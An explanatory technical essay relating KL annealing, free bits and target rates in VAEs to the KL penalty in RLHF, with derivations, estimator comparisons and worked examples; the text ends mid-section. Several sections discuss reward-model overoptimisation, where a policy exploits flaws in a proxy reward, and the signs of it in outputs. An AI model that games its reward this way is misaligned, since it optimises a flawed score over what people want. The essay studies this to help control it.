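# Using VAE remedies (KL annealing, free bits and target rates) to control the KL penalty in RLHF

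## The KL penalty in VAEs and in RLHF, and how each goes wrong

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q, KL(p, q) is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over samples x from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) usually differ. A KL penalty subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a penalty weight β, from the score that a training procedure maximises. Training then favours moving away from the comparison distribution only when this raises the score by more than it raises the penalty.

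Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train with a KL penalty weighted by a coefficient β. A VAE compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it, and the penalty limits how much information the code holds. RLHF tunes a language model towards responses that people prefer, and the penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Setting β is hard in both, but VAE researchers ran into the problem first, and language-model training has methods similar to their remedies.

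### The VAE and its objective

A VAE consists of two neural networks and a prior. The encoder takes a data point x, such as an image or a sentence, and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over a latent variable z, a vector that does not appear in the data. The decoder takes a sample of z and outputs a distribution p(x|z) over data points. To generate something new, the model samples z from the prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, instead of from the encoder's distribution.

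Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that prior and decoder together give to the data. That requires an integral over every possible z, which is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound instead. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the bound by splitting log p(x) into two parts. One part is the KL from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior, the distribution over z that Bayes' rule would give for this x. That part cannot be negative, so the other part can never exceed log p(x). This other part is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

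ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x), p(z))

Here z is sampled from the encoder's output distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior. For one Gaussian latent dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the encoder's output matches the prior, and 0.82 nats when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5.

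In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) call the average of the KL term over the data the rate (R) and the average reconstruction loss the distortion (D), so the average ELBO is −(D + R). The rate is an upper bound on the information that z carries about x. Because the ELBO depends only on the sum, a model with a distortion of 90 and a rate of 10 has the same ELBO as one with a distortion of 100 and a rate of zero, even though z carries no information about x in the second model.

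Alemi and colleagues showed this on toy data generated from a two-valued latent variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with the observations. A flexible VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. The same model, trained to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5, reproduced the data equally well, reached a rate of 0.4999 and recovered the two original clusters. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results.

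### Posterior collapse

The problem is severe for text. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a VAE whose decoder predicts each word of a sentence from z and the words before it. An ordinary language model already predicts well from the earlier words alone, so z can remove only a little more distortion, while every nat in z adds a full nat to the penalty. In nearly all of their straightforward runs, the encoder ended up outputting the prior for every sentence and the KL term went to zero, a failure called posterior collapse.

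The problem is worse at the start of training, when the decoder has not yet learned to use z, so any information the encoder puts in z increases the KL penalty without improving reconstruction. The decoder learns the easy word-to-word statistics first. After that, hardly any gradient flows back to the encoder, and the model settles into a state that is hard to leave.

A collapsed text VAE can still write decent English, so the collapse may not show in its samples. Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, drew different values of z from the prior and had the decoder choose the most probable word at each step. The decoder produced the same sentence about a company's expected net income every time, because z made no difference to its output. When they instead sampled each word from the decoder's probabilities, the sentences were varied and mostly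 well formed.

Bowman and colleagues found that a VAE used its latent variables more when its decoder was weaker. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, a plain language model had a test loss of 100 per sentence. Their VAE, with two countermeasures against collapse, had a loss of 101, of which the KL was 2 nats. When they removed the decoder's access to earlier words, the plain model's loss rose to 135, while the VAE's rose only to 125, with a KL of 15 nats. Collapse still occurs in newer architectures. In *λ-VAE* (2026), 378 of the 512 latent dimensions effectively collapsed in a standard VAE with a decoder that predicts images pixel by pixel, despite a good likelihood.

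A VAE can also fail when the KL weight is too small. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports that the encoder then becomes nearly deterministic. The codes become isolated points, and the space between them may not decode to anything sensible. This happens less often with strong text decoders, and most of the VAE literature on penalty weights is about collapse.

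### The RLHF objective

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and the policy π(y|x) is the model itself. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which divergence is measured, usually a frozen copy of the one that training started from. A reward model is a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. RLHF then maximises

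E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score and the responses come from π. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using a reward model trained on labellers' choices of the best of four responses.

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β·(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from each response's reward. Suppose the reward model gives a response 2.0, the policy gives it a log-probability of −40 and the reference gives it −52. The difference is 12 nats. At β = 0.1, which they used for summaries of news articles, the penalty is 1.2, leaving 0.8. At β = 0.03, which they used for summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty is 0.36, leaving 1.64. They had rescaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs. A value of β means little without the reward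 scale, because doubling that scale has the same effect as halving β.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, because the penalty contains β·log π(y|x) and so is larger for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one response than for one that spreads it out. It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, since that model was trained on text like the reference's and its scores on very different text are unreliable. Finally, in their style tasks it was part of the task definition. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the KL term had to keep it coherent and on topic.

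Without the penalty, their run that rewarded positive sentiment produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily!". Samples from a run with only an entropy bonus were no more readable, which suggests that the penalty kept samples readable mainly by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

Keeping text coherent gives only limited protection, though. A bug in one of their runs flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and together these changes still kept the model close to natural language. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that labellers had been told to rate lowest.

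### Overoptimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want. Training maximises the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. The gold reward is a more accurate score used only for checking. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold model's reward first rose and then declined as the policy moved further from its starting point. The KL from the initial policy grew throughout reinforcement learning, so a long enough run with no penalty could go past the peak. Lambert, in *Reinforcement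 Learning from Human Feedback*, lists signs of this in the outputs: repeated text, sudden switches of language, many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that can be followed but reaches an extremely wrong answer.

Much recent training replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, which a rule or check computes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer extracted from a solution matches the known answer, and 0 otherwise. This weakens one of the three arguments for the penalty, because there is no learned score to drift out of range. However, checking the final answer does not check the reasoning or the style.

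### Too little KL, or too much

When training fails, the KL is typically too small in a VAE and too large in RLHF. An RLHF run starts at a KL of zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference, and training on the reward then moves the policy away from it. If the KL is still near zero late in the run, the policy has barely changed, which wastes computing time but is otherwise harmless. In a VAE, a KL near zero late in training means that the latent variable is useless.

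VAE researchers have three main remedies. KL annealing, or warm-up, starts the penalty weight near zero and raises it during training, so that the encoder can put information into z before the penalty reaches full strength. Free bits exempt a set amount of KL from the penalty. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes one version, which cuts the KL gradient for any latent dimension whose KL is below a threshold. Target-rate methods fix a KL value in advance and adjust the objective until training reaches it.

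Warm-up and free bits weaken the KL penalty, which is the wrong change when a policy is already exploiting its reward model. A target can either raise or lower the KL. Ziegler and colleagues used one because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For their two style tasks, they adjusted β during training to reach KL values of 6 and 10 nats.

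### KL to the reference and KL between steps

RLHF training usually involves a second KL divergence, between the policy being updated and the one that sampled the current batch of responses. It is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Ziegler et al. and Gao et al. both used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which samples a batch of responses and then takes several gradient steps on it. As each step moves the policy further from the one that sampled the batch, the batch becomes less reliable for updating it. PPO therefore clips the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities.

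*TROLL* (2025) traces this clipping to trust-region methods, which limit the KL between successive policies. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the limit as an average KL(π_old, π) below a small threshold δ. It also notes that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training with verifiable rewards, clips in a similar way. The old policy comes first in this step KL, whereas the current policy comes first in the reference KL.

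Many small policy updates can add up to a large KL from the initial policy. For example, shifting the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.005 nats between the old and new distributions. After ten such shifts in the same direction, the KL from the starting point is 0.5 nats, a hundred times that of a single step. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where the KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when they applied no penalty. They also point out that PPO's step limit slows this growth indirectly. Most of their runs had β = 0 but kept that limit, so "no KL penalty" in their results means no penalty on the KL from the initial policy.

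The terminology adds to the confusion. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, calls the reference penalty itself a trust-region penalty. When a paper reports that KL control did or did not matter, it helps to check whether the paper measured KL from the policy a few updates ago or from the policy before training.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The KL of a VAE with Gaussian distributions can be computed exactly from the formula above, but computing a language model's KL exactly would mean summing over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks used responses of 24 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^112 different responses. Training code therefore estimates the KL by averaging over responses sampled from the policy, using the probability that each model gives to every sampled token.

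*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three ways of estimating the KL from samples. Here ρ is the reference's probability of a sample divided by the policy's. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation, as multiples of the true KL, for two pairs of Gaussians.

| Estimator | Formula | Bias at KL 0.005 | Std. dev. at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Std. dev. at KL 0.5 |
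|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(log ρ)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the smaller KL, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. k1 is so noisy because its terms can be positive or negative. For example, if the policy gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.4, the k1 terms are 0.69 and −0.69, which cancel. The k3 terms are 0.19 and 0.31, and can never be negative. A negative KL in a training log therefore doesn't prove there is a bug if the code uses k1. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise by Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact calculation.

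The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token terms. A total of 10 nats is 0.42 nats per token over a 24-token continuation, but only 0.01 over a 1,000-token solution. Averaging the terms instead of summing them in effect divides β by the response length, so a KL value or β from someone else's run is usable only if you know whether their code sums or averages.

A good estimate of the KL can still give a bad gradient. Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 when subtracted from the reward as a fixed number and when added to the loss and differentiated. Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the whole-response KL. In the loss, k1 has an expected gradient of zero because probabilities always sum to one. On average, the penalty then does nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model, even though β is set and the KL is logged.

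They trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, sampling from the current policy. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, unstable at several values of β with k1 in the loss, and collapsed with k3 in the reward. GRPO's usual choice, k3 in the loss, was stable despite its biased gradient, but k1 in the reward, which has an unbiased gradient, gave better models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that k2, although biased as an estimate of the KL's value, gives an unbiased gradient for the KL at a single token position when used in the loss, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

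## Where the two objectives match and where they differ

With a fixed reward and a fixed reference policy, the RLHF objective is an ELBO multiplied by β. Any change to the KL term of a VAE therefore has an exact counterpart in RLHF. The counterpart may not help, however, because a VAE trains its decoder along with its encoder, while RLHF starts from a working model and normally keeps the reward fixed.

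### The RLHF objective as an ELBO

Fix a prompt and write ref(y) for the reference policy's probability of a response y. Multiplying each of these probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling them to sum to one gives a new distribution:

p(y) = ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses

Its logarithm is log ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Putting that into the definition of KL(π, p) gives

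KL(π, p) = KL(π, ref) − E[r]/β + log Z

and multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β·KL(π, ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, p)

The left side is the RLHF objective. Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means minimising the KL from the policy to p. That KL is zero only when π equals p, so p is the only optimum, and the best attainable value is β·log Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the same holds across many prompts, because the objective is an average of separate terms, one per prompt. Z must also be finite, and Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that it always is when the reward has an upper limit. Dymetman traces this form of optimum to control theory work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

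Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, Z is 1.98 and the responses have probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 under p. The expected reward under p is 1.02 and its KL from the reference is 0.34 nats, so the objective is 0.68, which is log Z. The reference policy scores 0.40, which is lower than log Z by 0.28, the reference policy's KL from p.

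Dividing the identity by β makes the match with the VAE plain:

E[r/β] − KL(π, ref) = log Z − KL(π, p)

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(encoder, prior) = log p(x) − KL(encoder, true posterior)

| VAE | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Latent variable z | Response y |
| Encoder | Policy |
| Prior | Reference policy |
| Log-likelihood from the decoder | r/β |
| Log-probability of the data, log p(x) | log Z |
| True posterior | Optimal policy p |
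| Rate | KL from policy to reference |
| Distortion | −E[r]/β |

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reach the same result from Bayes' rule. They set β to 1 and introduce a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for a response y with probability exp(r(y)), which requires rewards of zero or below. The optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over responses, given that the variable is "yes". For instance, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

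Other values of β change the strength of the evidence. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood because a reward doesn't have to be the log-probability of anything.

The identity also helps with reading training logs. At a given β and reward, the objective differs from −β·KL(π, p) only by a constant, so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses reward minus penalty to compare methods. If two runs at β = 0.1 differ by 0.05 in that quantity, the run with the higher value is 0.5 nats closer to the optimal policy, although we can't compute either run's distance by itself.

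Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL term does more than stabilise training. Maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect, whereas adding the KL term makes the target a whole distribution. They also cite Generative Distributional Control as support, because it gets comparable results by minimising a KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

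I would expect this argument to persuade most where variety matters.

For a task with one best answer, a policy that always gives that answer may be what the user wants, and a designer who wants variety could include it in the reward. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. They concede that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as β.

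The reading separates two possible reasons for a bad result. Either the optimal policy p is itself bad, because the reward or β is wrong, or training has failed to get close to p. Better optimisation fixes the second problem, but if p is bad it makes the result worse by moving the policy closer to p.

### Where training starts

An RLHF run starts with the KL at zero, its minimum, so the gradient of the KL is also zero there. For a small step away from the reference, the KL grows with the square of the step size, while the expected reward grows linearly. In the three-response example, moving from the reference to the optimal policy for β = 10 raises the expected reward by 0.046 and the KL by 0.0023 nats. At β = 1, the penalty for that move is a twentieth of the gain in reward.

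However large β is, the penalty therefore cannot block the first step if that step is small enough. It also adds no noise to the step, because the policy and the reference still give every sampled token the same probability.

If training stalls at the start, the reward is a more likely cause than the KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that the gradient vanishes when the penalised reward varies little across the policy's responses. At the start, that variation comes entirely from the reward. A model that fails every sampled maths problem gets no signal from a verifiable reward, and lowering β does not change that.

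A VAE encoder usually starts from random weights, so its output does not match the prior and the KL penalty has a nonzero gradient from the first step. For one Gaussian dimension, the derivative of the KL is μ with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to the standard deviation. At μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 these are 1 and −1.5, so the penalty pushes the mean down towards 0 and the standard deviation up towards 1. Any opposing gradient has to come through the decoder, which is still untrained.

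Starting the encoder exactly at the prior would remove the KL penalty's initial pull, but z would then carry no information about x, so nothing would train the decoder to use it. RLHF avoids this problem because the reward model or checker already works before the policy's first update.

### A learned decoder and a frozen reward

A VAE's decoder can also change during training so that z becomes unnecessary. If it predicts x equally well whatever z is, the true posterior equals the prior, and an encoder that ignores x is optimal. The equivalent in RLHF would be a reward that gives every response the same score, which would make the reference policy optimal. The policy cannot cause this when the reward is frozen, because it can only move probability between responses whose scores are fixed.

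A KL that stays near zero late in an RLHF run has a different explanation from posterior collapse. The reward may barely distinguish between the responses, β may be large relative to the reward's scale, or the optimiser may be making little progress.

Alemi and colleagues found that a small change in β could make a VAE stop using z. They trained one architecture, with a powerful decoder that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, on MNIST images of handwritten digits. All values except β are in nats.

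| β | Rate | Distortion | Rate + distortion (negative ELBO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 |

The rate fell from 6.2 nats to almost nothing between β = 1.0 and β = 1.1, while the ELBO changed by only 0.3. At β = 1.1 the model still generated good-looking digits, but its reconstructions were unrelated to the input; for example, it reconstructed an 8 as a 3.

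### Why β sets the KL in RLHF but may not in a VAE

Alemi and colleagues explain this sensitivity through the lowest distortion attainable at each rate. If the encoder, decoder and prior are all flexible enough, that frontier is a straight line, D = H − R, where H is the entropy of the data. With a penalty weight of β, the loss is then

D + βR = H + (β − 1)R

When β is above 1, the loss is lowest at a rate of zero. When β is below 1, it is lowest at a rate of H, where z describes the data completely. When β is exactly 1, every rate from zero to H gives the same loss. No value of β therefore selects a particular rate between zero and H.

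This is why z held almost no information when the toy model in the previous section was trained with the ELBO. To reach a rate of 0.5 nats, Alemi and colleagues had to put the target into the loss, minimising D + |0.5 − R|. Real models do not reach the straight line, but they can come close enough that models with very different rates have nearly the same ELBO. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, 14 of their models had ELBOs within about 0.8 nats of the best, with rates from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

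RLHF has a similar frontier, the highest expected reward attainable at each KL from the reference, but with a frozen reward it always curves. To see this, write λ for 1/β, so that p(y) is proportional to ref(y)·exp(λ·r(y)), and take all averages and variances under p. Then:

d(log Z)/dλ = E[r]

dE[r]/dλ = Var(r)

KL(p, ref) = λ·E[r] − log Z

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, give the last of these formulas, though they write β for what is λ here. Differentiating it gives E[r] + λ·Var(r) − E[r], and the two E[r] terms cancel:

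dKL/dλ = λ·Var(r)

Dividing dE[r]/dλ by dKL/dλ gives the slope of the frontier:

dE[r]/dKL = 1/λ = β

β is therefore the extra reward gained per extra nat of KL along the frontier. At the optimum for β = 0.1, another 0.01 nats would add about 0.001 reward. If the reference can produce at least two responses with different rewards, Var(r) is positive and the KL rises steadily as β falls, so β and KL correspond one to one for KLs below an upper limit. The slope keeps falling as the KL grows, so the frontier has no straight segment where several KLs would be optimal for the same β. This still holds after averaging over prompts, provided the reward varies on at least one of them.

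*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also notes that varying the weight traces the best trade-off between reward and KL. The frontier for the three-response example is as follows.

| β | KL from the reference | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| 0.25 | 2.11 | 1.96 |

Raising β from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the KL from 0.34 to 0.27 nats, with no sudden collapse. VAE training differs because it does not freeze both the decoder and the prior. If it did, the encoder would also have a single optimum for each β.

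*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimum is also unique for a fixed KL budget. It also shows that any policy within the budget whose expected reward is within ε of the best must be within ε/β nats of the optimal policy. For ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.5 nats at β = 0.1 and 5 nats at β = 0.01, so at small β two policies can earn almost the same reward and still produce quite different text.

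The derivation is also relevant to a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. Bai and colleagues found that expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL during RLHF. If Var(r) stays near a constant σ² as λ grows, the gain in reward is λσ² and the KL is ½λ²σ², so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). Reward therefore rises by one standard deviation at a KL of half a nat and by two at a KL of two nats. This gives the shape of the frontier, but a policy partway through training may not be on it.

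### Binary rewards, and how real runs depart from the optimum

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the frontier has a simple formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the reference is correct with probability a, the β whose optimal policy is correct with probability m satisfies

1/β = log(m/(1 − m)) + log((1 − a)/a)

The same β produces different KLs on different prompts. A 90% success rate requires a β of 0.23 on a prompt where the reference succeeds 10% of the time, which gives a KL of 1.76 nats. It requires a β of 0.45 where the reference succeeds half the time, which gives a KL of 0.37 nats. If β is 0.23 on both prompts, the second reaches a 98.8% success rate with a KL of 0.63 nats.

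The KL changes smoothly with β but can change quickly. If the reference policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, lowering β from 0.143 to 0.088 raises the optimal policy's success rate from 10% to 90% and its KL from 0.6 to 8.0 nats.

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's KL from the reference approaches −log a, where a is the reference's success rate. This is 2.3 nats for a reference that succeeds 10% of the time. In this limit, the optimal policy is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. A measured KL above −log a shows that the policy has also changed in ways that weren't needed to answer correctly.

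Dymetman gives a toy case in which the trained policy collapses onto a few responses. The responses were the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The reference was correct about 35% of the time. The trained policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not learn the rule. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The ideal policy would have used all nine correct sequences at a KL of at most 1.05 nats, while Dymetman's figures imply a KL of at least 1.5 nats for the collapsed policy.

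A large language model is far more flexible than this, but it may still be unable to represent p exactly. The optimum is unique among all distributions, but several settings of a network's weights may be equally good. Runs with the same β can also end at different KLs, as Ziegler and colleagues' style-task runs did.

Many runs with verifiable rewards never get near p. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, point out that at β = 0.001, p multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by e^1000. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on maths problems with the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers set to 5,000, 2,000 or 200 times β. Accuracy levelled off sooner at the larger ratios but ended lower at the smaller ones.

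The optimal policies for these three settings are practically identical, since even a factor of e^200 would remove almost every wrong answer. The differences must therefore come from how training proceeds, including how the algorithm rescales rewards, how it clips updates and when it stops. With β this small, the formula for p is of little use for predicting a run's final KL.

### A bound on a proxy

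Raising the ELBO is useful because the ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x), which measures how well the model predicts real data. The RLHF objective is a lower bound on β·log Z, which depends on the reward model's own scores. If those scores are wrong, tightening the bound brings the policy closer to the wrong distribution. One cannot detect this error from any identity between the objectives. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want.

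Suppose that response C in the three-response example scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model, so that the gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The expected gold reward is 0.20 under the reference policy. As β falls to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it changes to 0.25, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.04, while the proxy reward rises at every step. This is a small example of overoptimisation, and it occurs even though each policy is the exact optimum for its β.

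*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) quantifies the loss from optimizing a proxy reward instead of the gold reward. When policies are scored by the gold reward minus the KL penalty, the policy that is optimal for the proxy scores below the best possible policy by exactly β times the KL between the two. In the example at β = 1, the shortfall is 0.36. In practice nobody can compute it, because that would require the gold reward.

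Taking the Bayesian reading literally can make matters worse, because the policy would favour responses with uncertain rewards. These are often the responses where the reward model's errors do most harm. If the reward of a response is uncertain, averaging exp(r/β) over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of β·log E[exp(r/β)]. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that this is never below the average reward. For example, if the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average is 1, but the effective reward at β = 0.5 is 1.66.

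### Retraining the reward model during RL

Some training pipelines collect new human comparisons of the policy's recent outputs and retrain the reward model on them during RL. Each new reward model changes both p and Z, so the policy no longer has a fixed target distribution. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes the same qualification about its own method, in which the implied reward changes as the policy learns. The identity holds for the reward at any moment, but it does not show that training maximises a single reward.

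Retraining the reward model changes the constant β·log Z, so values of the objective from before and after retraining are not comparable. The same β may also lead to a different KL if the new scores have a different spread. Rescaling the scores after each retraining avoids this.

Retraining the reward model also removes the advantage that RLHF has at the start. By then the policy has already moved away from the reference, so the penalty has a gradient and can pull the policy back before the new reward has had much effect. RLHF still differs from a VAE in how the reward model is trained. A VAE trains its decoder and encoder on the same objective, so the decoder can improve that objective by making z unnecessary. A reward model is trained to predict human comparisons, and giving every response the same score would not improve its predictions.

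## Choosing a fixed penalty weight, or none

The simplest way to set β is to train one model at each of several constant weights and keep the best one. This can be risky for a VAE because a small change in β can have a large effect. In the digit model of Alemi and colleagues, raising β from 1.0 to 1.1 was enough to make the latent variable carry no information. RLHF should be much less sensitive to small changes in β. Problems with constant weights in RLHF come mostly from the scale of the reward and from stopping training before it converges. For some tasks, the best constant is zero.

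### The KL that a constant weight should give

Suppose that, for one prompt, the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the exponent of the Gaussian, the optimal policy's factor of exp(r/β) adds r/β:

−r²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + σ²/(2β²)

The right side is another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of σ²/β, plus a constant. Because the variance does not change with β, the previous section's formulas for a constant variance are exact here:

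mean reward = σ²/β

KL = σ²/(2β²)

Solving the second formula for β gives the weight for a target KL, β = σ/√(2·KL). With σ = 1, β is about 0.29 for a target of 6 nats and about 0.22 for 10 nats.

| β (σ = 1) | KL in nats | Mean reward | Reference responses that score above this mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.289 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 0.224 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 in 260,000 |
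| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 1 in 10²³ |

The KL varies with the inverse square of β, so raising β by 10% lowers the KL by 17%. A sweep for RLHF can therefore use widely spaced weights, such as 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, with little risk of skipping every useful value, although each step changes the ideal KL by a factor of about ten.

### Where the Gaussian estimate fails

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of the estimate. At β = 0.1, it assumes the rewards stay Gaussian out to ten standard deviations above the mean, where samples from the reference policy are too rare to ever observe. Real reward distributions usually end well before that point.

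A binary reward is the extreme case. If the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the Gaussian formula predicts a KL of 4.5 nats at β = 0.1 and 450 nats at β = 0.01. The true KL is 2.3 nats at both weights, which is the upper limit −log a from the previous section.

Rewards with a heavier upper tail cause the opposite error. Suppose the reward follows an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1. The ideal KL is then 3.2 nats at β = 1.2 and 7.6 nats at β = 1.1, where the Gaussian formula gives 0.35 and 0.41. As β approaches 1, the KL grows without limit. An actual reward model has a maximum score, so the growth would eventually stop, but in this range a small change in β still changes the KL greatly, which is the closest the ideal RLHF objective comes to the VAE's sensitivity.

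Sampling many responses from the reference policy and weighting each one by exp(r/β) avoids assuming any shape. Ziegler and colleagues did this for a small model whose reward was a classifier's log-odds that a text was positive, to estimate the best attainable reward without training anything. The method only works for small KLs. With 1,000 samples, the estimated KL cannot exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which it reaches when a single sample carries all the weight. An estimate of 10 nats needs at least 22,000 samples for each prompt, and Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly draw enough samples to cover the larger KLs their trained policies reached.

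### The scale of the reward

Doubling every reward doubles σ, which quadruples the KL at a fixed β. Normalising the reward avoids this. Ziegler and colleagues normalised rewards to variance 1 over prompts and responses together, but the σ in the formula is the spread among responses to the same prompt. Part of the total variance comes from some prompts having higher average rewards than others, and adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. If half of the total variance lies between prompts, σ² is 0.5, and a β of 0.29 gives 3 nats instead of 6.

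A practical way to estimate σ is to sample perhaps eight responses from the reference policy for each of a few hundred prompts, compute the variance of the rewards within each prompt, and average these variances. If the average is 0.49, σ is 0.7, and the β for 6 nats is 0.7/√12, or about 0.20. For the reasons above, this β is only a centre for the sweep.

GRPO changes the scale of the reward during training. It subtracts the average reward of the sampled responses to a prompt from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy's success rate on the prompt is a, that standard deviation is about √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.14 at 2%. Dividing the reward by the standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by it. A β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.02 at a success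 rate of 50% and like 0.0056 at 2%, and its effect changes again as the policy improves. When every sampled response to a prompt earns the same reward, the reward contributes no gradient and only the penalty acts.

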